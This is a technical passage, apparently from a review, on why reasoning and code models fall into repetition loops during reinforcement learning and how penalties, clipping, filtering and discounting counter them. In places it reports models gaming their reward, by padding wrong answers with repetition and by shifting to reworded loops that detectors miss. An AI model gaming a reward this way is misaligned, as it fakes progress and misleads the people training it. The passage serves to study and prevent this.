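They suspected that the policy had moved too far from the original model into an unstable region. A KL penalty should counter this, so they tried coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. Both slowed learning without preventing the junk. The penalties were weak relative to the advantages. Even at 0.01, a token that has become ten times as likely is penalized by only about 0.023, while a typical advantage is around 1. A much stronger penalty might have kept the policy stable, but it would presumably have slowed learning further.

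Yu and colleagues left out the KL penalty because they expect a model to move far from its starting point when it learns long reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues also left it out, arguing that an automatic verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate when the policy changes. Neither argument concerns repetition, so the kernel runs are more relevant, and they are evidence against small KL penalties as a remedy.

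Baronio and colleagues delayed the appearance of junk until step 100 by combining two changes. They switched to the constant divisor of Dr. GRPO and clipped the gradient norm at 0.05. The gradient is the list of changes that an update would make to the model's weights, before the learning rate scales them, and its norm is their overall size. If the norm is 0.5, a limit of 0.05 shrinks every change to a tenth of its size.

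They made the two changes together and did not test either one alone, so the effects cannot be separated. The constant divisor gives failed long outputs their full weight, but according to the blog post it also lowered the gradient norm considerably, so it may have helped mainly by making the updates gentler.

The junk output still appeared, only later. Baronio and colleagues avoided it in the published model by stopping training after only 40 steps. They also note that QwQ-32B had already been heavily trained after its base stage, which may make it easier to destabilise than a model without that training.

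### When entropy is too low or too high

*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It equals −Σ p · log p over all tokens, which is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1.39 if four tokens share it equally.

In their first runs with PPO and GRPO, Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly, and the outputs in some groups became nearly identical.

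*DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale* attributes the fall in entropy during training partly to the upper limit on probability ratios. With a limit of 20 percent, a token at probability 0.01 is capped at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is capped at 1.08, which is no restriction because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Likely tokens can therefore become near-certain while unlikely ones gain slowly. Raising the limit to 28 percent (*Clip-Higher*) lets unlikely tokens grow faster. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes at least 16 rounds of sampling instead of 22.

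The upper clipping limit may affect loops as well as duplicates. The token that would end a loop is often an unlikely one, and a tight limit slows the policy in learning to choose it. Yu and colleagues did not test this, but they report that Clip-Higher, which raises the limit, kept entropy up, made samples more diverse and increased the AIME score from 36 to 38 percent.

Raising the limit does not always help. In *Tricks or Traps?*, a higher limit slowed the fall in entropy for models that had been trained further after the base stage, but it barely changed entropy in base models and made some of them less accurate. Baronio and colleagues' model still produced junk even though they used the 28 percent limit from the start.

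Very high entropy is also a warning sign, which Yu and colleagues associate with gibberish and repetition. The link to repetition is surprising, because a model in a loop is almost certain of its next token and higher temperatures make loops less common. A likely explanation is that a degraded policy produces some outputs that loop and others that ramble.

The average entropy can hide such a mixture. If healthy outputs average 0.5, and a tenth of the batch now loops with entropy 0 while another tenth rambles with entropy 1.0, the batch average is still 0.5. Logging the entropy of each output separately would reveal the change.

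*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) examines how gibberish starts in a reasoning model. Entropy had spiked at the points where the gibberish began, but the most likely token was still a sensible continuation, often "the". The three most likely tokens together typically held 70 percent of the probability. The rest was spread over an enormous number of other tokens, each very unlikely, and the sampler had drawn one of them.

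The report suggests *min-p* sampling, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.05 and the top token has probability 0.4, it discards tokens below 0.02. This method is meant to reduce garbled output, not loops, and discarding unlikely tokens might make loops harder to leave, for the same reason that lowering the temperature does.

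### Outputs that reach the length limit

Many loops end only because the software cuts them off, so what the policy learns from them depends on how the trainer treats truncated outputs. The trainer can score these outputs as failures, subtract a penalty for length, or exclude them from the update.

Suppose one of four programs passes, two fail normally, and the fourth loops until the limit. If the loop scores 0 like the other failures, its advantage is −0.58 and the update discourages it. If the trainer excludes it, the update doesn't directly discourage it.

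When no program passes, scoring the loop as 0 also has no effect, because all rewards are equal. Scoring it as −1 gives it an advantage of −1.73 but gives the three failing programs 0.58 each, so the update makes wrong programs more likely simply because they ended.

The argument for excluding truncated outputs from training is that their reasoning may be sound but unfinished. Yu and colleagues found that excluding them made training much more stable and raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 percent. They later added a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at the limit of 20,480, which raised the score from 38 to 41 percent. These scores measure accuracy, not repetition.

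*rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports the opposite result for a model that runs Python code while solving mathematics problems. Excluding truncated outputs brought no benefit and increased their share. The report suggests that many of these outputs were repetitive and that, without a negative signal, nothing discouraged the model from repeating itself. The final recipe keeps truncated outputs and treats them as failures. During the first stage of training, which had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the clip ratio rose above 10 percent several times but fell again within a few steps each time.

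Of the studies here, only *Tricks or Traps?* measured repetition itself, and its results seem to support exclusion. Among the truncated outputs of an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, the share that repeated themselves without ending grew during training, but with exclusion it dropped and stayed low.

The two findings can both be true because the studies count different things. Hypothetically, 100 of 1,000 outputs might reach the limit without exclusion, 60 of them repetitive, while with exclusion 200 of 1,000 reach it, 80 of them repetitive. The repetitive share of truncated outputs would fall from 60 to 40 percent, but the repetitive share of all outputs would rise from 6 to 8 percent. A trainer who wants to know whether exclusion reduces looping needs the share of all outputs.

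The effect of excluding truncated outputs probably also depends on the length limit. In *Tricks or Traps?*, exclusion clearly improved accuracy with a limit of 8,000 tokens, where many truncated outputs were reasonable but long. With a limit of 20,000, more of the truncated outputs were repetitive or endless, the benefit nearly vanished, and exclusion made responses longer. This fits the explanation in *rStar2-Agent* that exclusion removes a penalty which is misleading when the reasoning was sound but useful when the output was a loop.

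Some outputs continue after the answer is complete. *Ring-Zero* compared two format rules. Under the looser rule, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The stricter rule requires the end marker directly after the answer's closing tag and prevented growth from what the report calls "trailing garbage". A code trainer could apply a similar rule to text after the finished program. This would also catch the loops in accepted outputs that a constant divisor reinforces at full strength.

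### When the sampling and training software disagree

Most large training set-ups use one program to generate outputs quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this mismatch affects *mixture-of-experts* models more. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks it uses.

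Most differences between the probabilities that the sampling and training software assign to the same token are harmless, but a few are large. *LongCat-Next* (2026), about a model that handles several kinds of media as tokens, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling software and as low as 0.01 in the training software. For the other tokens in the same outputs, the average difference was about 0.001. The sampler can thus produce a token 40 times as often as the training software's probabilities imply, and if the output earns a reward, the update reinforces a token that is effectively noise under those probabilities.

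*LongCat-Next* reports that a few such tokens, or even one, often caused a whole sequence to collapse. Batches with more of these tokens also had higher entropy and larger gradients. Several remedies delayed the surge in entropy by only a few steps, but strictly filtering out the affected data prevented it. This suggests that the mismatch helps cause the instability and is not merely a symptom.

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write GPU kernels over three turns and saw abnormally high entropy, gradient norms and perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to a model. They suspected a mismatch between training and sampling probabilities, so they filtered the outputs. They kept an output only if the geometric mean of the ratios between its tokens' training and sampling probabilities was between 0.999 and 1.001. They also rejected any output in which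 a single token's ratio fell below 0.0001.

The filter made training much steadier, but it did not by itself raise the share of kernels that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference. That share rose only after Liu, Xu and colleagues changed the reward and how they selected samples. They did not measure repetition.

Their filter might miss the kind of token that *LongCat-Next* describes. A token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01 has a ratio of 0.025, far above the cut-off for single tokens. If all other tokens match exactly, the average also passes once the output is longer than about 3,700 tokens. Each turn in their set-up could have up to 8,192 tokens, so the filter would most easily let through long outputs, which have the most room for loops.

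*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by comparing ordinary set-ups with a system in which training and inference probabilities agree exactly. The mismatch alone was enough to destabilise training in a wide range of conditions, and careful combinations of existing corrections came close to the performance of the exact system. These results concern stability, and unstable training does not necessarily produce loops.

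*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows during training, along with noise in the gradients, rather than being a fixed rounding error. It proposes lowering the learning rate when the average response length surges, which it identifies as a reliable early warning. This kept training stable and reduced the mismatch. Loops, rambling or longer reasoning could each cause a surge in length, so the signal does not show which of them the remedy prevented.

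The same explanation could apply to the Kevin run. Baronio and colleagues sampled with vLLM, a program built for fast generation, and trained with separate software, so a mismatch was possible. They do not consider this explanation in their diagnosis. If the mismatch did grow during their run, gradient clipping could also have delayed the junk by making updates smaller and so slowing that growth.

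## Penalties for repetition, in the reward and during generation

Gentler updates can delay a breakdown, but they do not discourage loops. A penalty in the reward does, because the policy learns from it. A penalty applied during generation changes which tokens the software picks but does not change the policy.

### A penalty on each repeated token

Yeo and colleagues added a penalty to the reward after their mathematics model began to pad wrong answers with repetition. In Python, the algorithm is:

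```python
def repetition_penalty(tokens, n, penalty):
    seen = set()
    reward = [0] * len(tokens)
    for j in range(len(tokens) - n + 1):
        ngram = tuple(tokens[j : j + n])
        if ngram in seen:
            for t in range(j, j + n):
                reward[t] = penalty
        seen.add(ngram)
    return reward
```

The function starts with an empty set of n-grams and a reward of 0 for every token. It then checks the n-gram starting at each token of the response, in order. If the n-gram is new, the function adds it to the set. Otherwise, it applies the penalty to every token in the current copy.

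Take n = 3, a penalty of −0.05, and the ten tokens `total = 0 ⏎ total = 0 ⏎ return total`, where ⏎ is a line break:

| Start | 3-gram | Seen before? | Tokens that get −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total = 0` | No | – |
| 2 | `= 0 ⏎` | No | – |
| 3 | `0 ⏎ total` | No | – |
| 4 | `⏎ total =` | No | – |
| 5 | `total = 0` | Yes | 5, 6, 7 |
| 6 | `= 0 ⏎` | Yes | 6, 7, 8 |
| 7 | `0 ⏎ return` | No | – |
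| 8 | `⏎ return total` | No | – |

Tokens 5 to 8, the second copy of the line, get −0.05 each, for a total of −0.20. The first copy gets no penalty. Tokens 6 and 7 belong to two repeated 3-grams but are penalized only once, because the function sets the value instead of adding to it.

In one set of runs, Yeo and colleagues used n = 40 and a penalty of −0.05. With these settings, the `count_vowels` loop from earlier sections receives no penalty at 10 copies, because no 40-gram has occurred twice. The eleventh copy completes a repeated 40-gram and brings the total penalty to −2.0 at once. At 30 copies, the total is −5.8.

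In the same runs, the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 at length zero to 0 at the maximum length. One more token adds at most about 0.0011 to this reward, at the steepest point of the cosine curve, so the penalty on an exactly repeated token is about 45 times the largest gain from padding. Yeo and colleagues still found that a stronger penalty was needed when training accuracy was low, and they suggest future work could adjust it during training.

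The test of the penalty compared two training runs of Llama-3.1-8B with the cosine reward, one with the penalty and one without. The run with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and scored higher on benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. The comparison measured accuracy and length but not the share of looping responses, and it included only one run of each type.

Yeo and colleagues also found that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole response. Their explanation is that the model learns more easily when the penalty marks where the repetition occurred. If a response has 6,000 tokens of sound reasoning and then a 2,000-token loop, a single deduction penalizes both parts equally. Penalties on individual tokens don't fully solve this, because the return at an early token also includes later penalties. How far back a penalty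 reaches depends on the discount factor, which the next section covers.

### Penalties on the whole response

GRPO normally gives each response a single reward, so a repetition penalty used with it tends to be a single number too. Chen and colleagues made the penalty part of a format check in their code training. A response fails if any string of at least 32 characters occurs at least 8 times, or if it breaks another rule, such as the requirement for exactly one complete code block after the reasoning. Failing lowers the reward by 0.9, and passing adds a small bonus for long reasoning and for certain keywords. The total is limited to the range from −1 to 1.

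Leaving out that bonus and a small reward for improving on earlier attempts, the totals are:

| Tests passed | Passes the format check | Fails the format check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| At least half | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 | −0.9 |
| None | −0.1 | −1.0 |

A correct program in a repetitive response therefore gets a lower reward than a half-correct program in a response without repetition. But its reward can still be the highest in its group. If the other 15 programs pass no tests and score −0.1, the repetitive response gets an advantage of about 3.9, and the update reinforces the loop along with the code. So the check is weakest on hard problems, where correct programs are rare.

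The bonus for long reasoning also affects only programs that fail at least one test, because a fully correct program in a clean response already earns the maximum reward of 1. The bonus is a small version of the incentive that led Yeo and colleagues' model to pad its answers, and the repetition check limits how the policy can exploit it. Chen and colleagues do not compare training with and without the check, so the check's effect on repetition is unknown.

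Abdin and colleagues used a graded penalty in the mathematics training of Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It is based on 5-grams that occur more than five times, and takes the larger of two numbers:

R_rep = −max(share of 5-grams that occur more than five times, count of the most frequent one / (number of words / 5))

A response that only repeats one sentence of five or more words gets an R_rep of about −1, and one that only repeats a single word gets about −5. The final reward is 8/13 of the accuracy score plus 1/13 of R_rep, so the repeated sentence lowers the reward by only about 0.08. For comparison, a correct answer of moderate length receives about 0.92 more than a long wrong one.

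The accuracy score is −0.5 both for a long wrong answer and for an output that never ends. If a loop starts after the reasoning block has closed and runs to the limit, only the repetition term distinguishes it from a long wrong answer. The term's effect on the advantage depends on the other answers in the group. With four correct answers, three long wrong ones and one loop, the wrong answers each get an advantage of −0.96 and the loop gets −1.12. If the seven other answers are all long and wrong, they get +0.38 each and the loop gets −2.65. These figures assume that the loop fills the response and that the other answers get no repetition penalty.

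Abdin and colleagues' model looped about as often after reinforcement training as before it. They report no run without the repetition penalty, so looping might have increased without it.

*ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, penalizes three patterns: immediate repeats of one to five tokens, any token that makes up more than 15 percent of the response, and four or more identical characters in a row. The penalty has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for accuracy. The rule about identical characters would not suit code, since one level of Python indentation is usually four spaces.

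### Code that has to repeat

The table shows three of these penalties for the same pieces of text. It uses the simplified token counts from the section on measurement and counts each token as a word for the penalty from Abdin and colleagues. The last column gives R_rep before weighting.

| Text | Yeo and colleagues, n = 40 | Chen and colleagues | Abdin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of `total = 0` | −5.8 | Fails | −1.14 |
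| The same loop with numbered variables | 0 | Passes | 0 |
| 30 useful tests, ten for each of three expected values | 0 | Passes, but fails if the tests are indented inside a function | −0.37 |
| A 300-token program, drafted in the reasoning and copied into the answer | −15 | Passes | 0 |

All three penalize the plain loop and miss the renamed one. They disagree on useful code. The 5-gram rule penalizes the tests because text such as `== 2 ⏎ assert count_vowels` recurs whenever the expected value is the same. The 40-gram rule ignores the tests but heavily penalizes a program that the model drafts and then copies. In the settings above, a correct answer earns at most 2, so the deduction of 15 for copying the draft would far outweigh it.

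Verbatim copies of a whole solution are probably less common in mathematics, where the final answer is short. In code training, running the detector separately on the reasoning and the program would avoid penalizing the copied draft. This would not help with the test file, because the repetition there is inside the program.

### Stopping a loop during a rollout

A detector can also stop a looping rollout before it reaches the length limit. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, stopping at token 3,000 saves more than four fifths of the computation for that output. The detector could look for repeated text or for a long run of tokens that the policy assigned probabilities close to 1, as happens in an exact loop. The probability rule would need to require a longer run for code, because a model copying its own draft also assigns a probability close to 1 to every token.

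The trainer must still decide whether to score the stopped rollout as a failure or exclude it from the update, as with outputs cut off at the length limit.

### Repetition penalties during generation

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score called a *logit*. The usual *repetition penalty* during generation lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared. Lazaridis and colleagues describe the standard method, in which the software divides a positive logit by the penalty and multiplies a negative one by it. A penalty of 1 changes nothing. The same penalty applies whether the token has appeared once or a hundred times.

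In this invented example, a model is writing a Rust program and has already used the macro `writeln!`. Its logit is 20. The alternative is `writable!`, which does not exist in Rust, has not appeared so far and has a logit of 17. If these are the only two options at temperature 1, the probabilities are:

| Penalty | Logit of `writeln!` | Logit of `writable!` | Probability of `writeln!` |
|---|---|---|---|
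| 1.00 | 20 | 17 | 95% |
| 1.15 | 17.4 | 17 | 60% |
| 1.30 | 15.4 | 17 | 17% |

Lazaridis and colleagues saw this kind of failure with Gemma 4 E4B. They asked it for a long Rust program that displays live data from a model server, and sampled 30 answers at each penalty, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. At 1.00, all 30 answers ended on their own. At 1.15, 29 did, and the other was still normal code when it reached the limit. At 1.30, only 8 ended on their own, and at least 20 of the 22 that reached the limit contained invented names or invalid syntax, including `writable!`.

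The larger 31B model ended all 30 answers at every setting. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that it prefers the correct token by a wider margin, although they did not measure the margins. The evidence that 1.15 is safe is also limited, because they used a single prompt and counted any answer that ended on its own as a pass, without compiling it.

Dong and colleagues found a much larger loss on ordinary exercises. With a repetition penalty, CodeLlama solved 9.2 percent of HumanEval, compared with 30.1 percent under plain greedy decoding. Code has to repeat symbols such as `=`, `(` and `[`, and the penalty makes each one less likely after its first use. Dong and colleagues also observed that the code often stopped too early. One likely reason is that the end marker has not yet appeared, so it gains probability as the penalty lowers the scores of other tokens.

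Using such a penalty for training rollouts creates another problem, because the software no longer samples from the policy's own probabilities. In the example, at a penalty of 1.30, the software picks `writable!` 83 percent of the time, although the policy gives it a probability of only 5 percent. This is a deliberate version of the mismatch between sampling and training software described in the previous section. The penalty also keeps loops out of the rollouts, so the reward cannot discourage them, and the policy may loop again when a user generates text without the penalty.

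### A penalty based on grammar

Dong and colleagues designed a penalty for code that leaves isolated symbols alone and targets repeated structures. They call it *RPG*, for Repetition Penalization based on Grammar. It works in three steps as the model writes:

1. A parser reduces the code so far to a sequence of grammar symbols, as in the definition of structural repetition in the first section.
2. A suffix array of this shorter sequence, like the one used for the repetition score, finds patterns that immediately repeat.
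3. The software multiplies the score of a token that would continue the pattern by 0.9 to the power of the number of repeats so far, then picks the token with the highest adjusted score.

The penalty is small at first and grows with each repeat. The factor is 0.59 after 5 repeats, 0.35 after 10, and 0.12 after 20. Suppose the scores are probabilities, with 0.8 for `elif` and 0.2 for the best alternative. The alternative then scores higher after 14 repeats, so the model can still write the twelve branches of the month function in the first section. If self-reinforcement has raised `elif` to 0.999 and the alternative has 0.001, it takes 66 repeats.

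Dong and colleagues tested CodeLlama on prompts from real repositories that tend to cause repetition, and on HumanEval:

| Method | Repository outputs that end before 4,096 tokens | Repository outputs that compile | Structural repetition in repository outputs | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 29.7% | 0.63 | 30.1% |
| Ordinary repetition penalty | 82.8% | 39.5% | 0.36 | 9.2% |
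| RPG | 88.9% | 63.8% | 0.34 | 32.5% |

RPG's figure for structural repetition is 0.34 in one of the paper's tables and 0.38 in another, so its advantage over the ordinary penalty on that measure is uncertain. The difference in the share of programs that compile is much larger, and RPG also raised that share for three other models and for programs in Go. It reduced the average time per output from 204 to 60 seconds because the outputs were shorter.

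The repetition-prone repository prompts make the improvement look larger than it would be in everyday use. On HumanEval's 164 exercises, RPG solves about four more than greedy decoding, which at least suggests that it does little harm to short programs.

Long repetitive files could be a problem for RPG. By the hundredth consecutive `assert` statement, its penalty factor would be about 0.00003, and a model would have to give the next one a probability above 99.997 percent to continue the sequence. RPG also needs text that follows a programming language's grammar, so it can't stop a loop in the reasoning that comes before the program. Dong and colleagues did not use RPG during reinforcement training.

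### Changing the weights instead

Lazaridis and colleagues wanted to avoid the side effects of a repetition penalty by changing the model itself. They made the single-neuron edit described earlier in Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of their four Gemma models. The neuron adds a small push towards the repeated answer at each token, and the edit reverses the sign of that push. This removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs used to choose the edit. When they instead switched off the three neurons in the same layer that most promoted looping, 4 loops remained, possibly because other neurons compensated.

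The single-neuron edit worked much less well on new prompts and random seeds. Loops fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 outputs, because the edit removed five and introduced three. The number of outputs that ended on their own also fell, from 90 to 81. A version that changes two neurons reduced loops from 6 to 1 but also left more answers unfinished. All these tests used factual lists, not code.

They compared their approach with *Antidoom*, a training method from the company Liquid AI. It finds the point where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer a different continuation there. On 400 new prompts drawn from Antidoom's training mixture, Qwen3.5-4B looped 181 times by Antidoom's detector. After Antidoom training with early stopping, it did not loop, and its benchmark scores stayed close to the original or improved. Without early stopping, after a full pass through the training data, 26 outputs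 looped and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 88 to 15 percent. Antidoom gave no improvement on Gemma 4 E4B, which looped in 18 of 96 outputs both before and after training.

### Loops that change form

Every detector leaves some repetition unpenalized, and training can push the policy towards it. Cheng and colleagues' model, for example, moved to reworded repetition. Thresholds also let some exact repetition through. The check used by Chen and colleagues, for example, does not penalize seven copies of a long line.

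A human review found 44 of 81 outputs repetitive. The detector built by Lazaridis and colleagues caught 36, and Antidoom's caught 26. The sample deliberately mixed flagged and unflagged outputs, so these are not general detection rates, but they show that reasonable detectors can miss repetitive outputs.

Loops can change form even without training. Lazaridis and colleagues asked two larger Gemma 4 models for difficult factual lists and tried a repetition penalty of 1.15 during generation. Each row covers 48 outputs:

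| Model | Penalty | Exact loop | Same list entry repeated | Endless self-correction | Ended on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | 1.00 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| 31B | 1.00 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |

The penalty helped the 26B model finish its answers. In the 31B model it removed most of the exact loops, but other failures replaced nearly all of them, mainly endless attempts to correct the same uncertain facts. A detector of exact loops would have shown a drop from 24 to 4, although only two more answers ended on their own.

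Antidoom training had a similar limitation. Of the 181 outputs in which it removed the detected loop, 113 still ran to the token limit. Some may have been useful answers that needed more tokens, and others may have rambled without exact repetition. Tests of a penalty therefore need to count how many outputs finish and how many are correct, as well as how many loop.

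## Discounting within a single response

A penalty on repeated tokens also counts against the tokens before them. The discount factor γ, applied here once per token, sets how quickly that effect fades with distance. Discounting also weakens the reward for a correct answer as it reaches earlier tokens, since that reward usually comes only at the last token. Yeo and colleagues concluded from training models on mathematics that the repetition penalty and the correctness reward need different discount factors.

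### Which tokens get the blame for a loop

Suppose the n-gram rule from the previous section penalizes 1,000 consecutive tokens by 0.05 each. At the first of them, the return from the penalties is

−0.05 · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹⁹)

At a token d places earlier, the return is γᵈ times as large:

| Position | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens before the first penalized token | −50 | −11.6 | −0.0002 |
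| 100 tokens before it | −50 | −28.6 | −1.8 |
| First penalized token | −50 | −31.6 | −5.0 |
| Halfway through the loop | −25 | −19.7 | −5.0 |
| Last token of the loop | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

At γ = 1, a sound step of reasoning 1,000 tokens before the loop receives the same penalty as the token that started the loop. Over many samples this would average out, because the same step would also lead to responses that don't loop. Within one batch it adds a lot of noise, since the penalty is −50 and the reward for a correct answer is at most 2. At γ = 0.99, nearly all the penalty falls within a few hundred tokens of the loop.

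The lower discount factor also limits the total penalty for a loop. However long the loop, the return can't fall below −0.05/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.99. The return at the first token of a 300-token loop is already −4.8, so it is hardly worse for a loop of 10,000 tokens.

Discounting that concentrates the penalty near the repeated tokens can also miss the real mistake, which may come earlier. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models often repeat an idea in different words before they start repeating exact text. If the rewording starts 300 tokens before the first penalized token, the first reworded token gets a return of about −23 at γ = 0.999 but only −0.25 at γ = 0.99.

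### Why a correct answer needs a different discount

When the only reward comes at the end of a response, the return at each token is that reward multiplied by γ once for every token between it and the end. At γ = 0.999, a final reward of 2 shrinks to about 0.0007 over 8,000 tokens. The credit halves every 693 tokens at γ = 0.999 and every 69 tokens at γ = 0.99. A good decision early in a long response would therefore get almost no credit for the correct answer it led to.

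If wrong answers have negative rewards, a discount also makes it worthwhile to delay them. With a reward of −1 and γ = 0.999, a response that ends 100 tokens from now has a return of −0.90, and one that ends 1,000 tokens from now has a return of −0.37. Repetition is an easy way to make the response longer. A reward of 0 for failure does not create this incentive.

Yeo and colleagues therefore changed PPO's advantage formula so that each kind of reward has its own discount:

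Âₜ = Σₗ Σₘ (γₘ)ˡ · rₘ,ₜ₊ₗ − V(sₜ)

Here m is the kind of reward, rₘ,ₜ₊ₗ is the reward of that kind l tokens after token t, and V(sₜ) is the value model's prediction at token t. The cosine reward for correctness, which includes the penalty for reaching the length limit, and the repetition penalty have separate discounts.

Suppose a response contains the 1,000-token loop but still ends in a correct answer worth 1.5. With γ = 1 for correctness and 0.99 for repetition, a token 1,000 places before the loop has a return of about 1.5, and the first penalized token has a return of −3.5. With γ = 1 for both rewards, both tokens have a return of −48.5, so the good reasoning looks as bad as the start of the loop.

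### What the pairs of discounts did to accuracy

Yeo and colleagues tested six pairs of discounts on the Llama-3.1-8B model from their other runs. The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly. TheoremQA covers theorems from mathematics, science, engineering and finance, and MMLU-Pro-1k is a set of 1,000 questions from many subjects.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
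|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement training | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

The table shows accuracy, mainly on mathematics, and not the share of repeated output. It therefore can't show which discount reduced repetition most.

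The evidence against discounting the correctness reward is strong. With γ = 1 for correctness, all three trained models beat the starting model on all four benchmarks. With γ = 0.999 they beat it only on MATH-500, and with γ = 0.99 the model did worse on all four.

The evidence for discounting the repetition penalty is much weaker. With the correctness reward's γ at 1, lowering the penalty's γ from 1 to 0.999 improved three of the four scores. Lowering it to 0.99 improved MATH-500 but left the other three scores lower than with no discount. The difference between 58.0 and 57.8 is one question out of 500. Yeo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a lower discount factor enforces the penalty effectively, and they used 0.99 in most of their other runs with the penalty.

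A low γ for correctness also changed how the model reasoned. It wrote "alternatively," more often and quickly gave up on approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. In one extract, a model trained at γ = 0.99 works on a problem about a quadratic p for which p(p(x)) = x has four real solutions. It considers whether p is a bijection, drops the idea, proposes to solve p(p(x)) − x = 0, then calls that complicated and looks for a better way.

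Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer were getting credit, so the policy undervalued the steps leading up to it. At γ = 0.99, a step 500 tokens before the answer keeps less than 1 percent of the reward, which supports this explanation. A repetition score would probably miss this kind of switching because it is not verbatim repetition. In their earlier runs, padding with repetition had made "alternatively," less common, so a count of that word can rise with switching and fall with repetition.

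### Discounts very close to 1

Most projects avoid the problem by not discounting. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, and researchers rarely explore other values. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is to avoid penalizing long responses relative to short ones. Hu and colleagues likewise say that a lower γ leads the policy to stop too early so that it gets its reward sooner, although their reported comparisons do not vary γ.

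Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They treat discounting as a small penalty per token and report that it shortened reasoning while preserving accuracy. Their theory uses *Blackwell optimality*, the property of a policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1.

These results can be consistent with those of Yeo and colleagues, because small differences in γ matter greatly over thousands of tokens. At γ = 0.99999, a reward of 2 is still worth 1.85 after 8,000 tokens, and each extra token reduces it by about 0.00002. This slightly penalizes padding a correct answer, while early tokens still receive most of the reward. However, Ayoub and colleagues' claim is about length and accuracy, and shorter reasoning does not necessarily contain a smaller share of repetition.

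Discounting does little to fix the problem with summed process rewards described earlier. In Cheng and colleagues' example, which has three thinking steps and six solving steps, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 per step would raise the first solving step's return from −0.17 to 0.70, which better matches its good score. But the thinking steps would have returns of 1.68, 1.42 and 1.34, so the update would still favour thinking over solving.

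### How λ differs from γ

PPO has a second parameter, λ, which can also limit how far blame and credit travel. It belongs to *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the usual way of calculating advantages with a value model. GAE starts with the surprise at each token, meaning the reward there plus the change in predicted value:

δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then adds up the surprises from that token onward:

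Âₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

Both parameters appear in the same product, but only γ changes the training objective. Setting γ below 1 makes a distant reward count for less. Setting λ below 1 leaves the reward's weight in the objective unchanged, but makes the advantage estimate depend more on the value model's predictions and less on what happened later in the response. If those predictions were perfect, λ would not change a token's average advantage.

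*TPPO* (2026) shows that with γ = 1 and a single pass-or-fail reward at the end, a token's true advantage is the change it makes in the probability of eventual success. If the policy rarely escapes a loop once it starts, the estimate should therefore assign most of the negative advantage to the loop's first token.

An invented example shows how this depends on the value model. A response is heading for success with probability 0.6 when it enters a 1,000-token loop, which ends at the length limit with a reward of 0. One value model lowers its prediction to 0.1 as soon as the loop begins. Another keeps predicting 0.6 until the end. With γ = 1, the advantages are:

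| Value model | λ | 100 tokens before the loop | First token of the loop | Middle of the loop | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the loop | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Detects the loop | 0.95 | −0.003 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Misses the loop | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Misses the loop | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

When λ = 0.95 and the value model is good, the penalty falls almost exactly on the tokens responsible for the loop. If the value model is bad, the penalty falls on the last few tokens and doesn't reach the start of the loop. Setting λ to 1 is less precise, but it doesn't depend on the value model to carry the signal back to earlier tokens.

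### When the value model is wrong

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) report in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that a faulty value model damaged training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, mostly on mathematics, with λ = 0.95. Accuracy fell and responses quickly became much shorter, whereas endless loops make responses longer.

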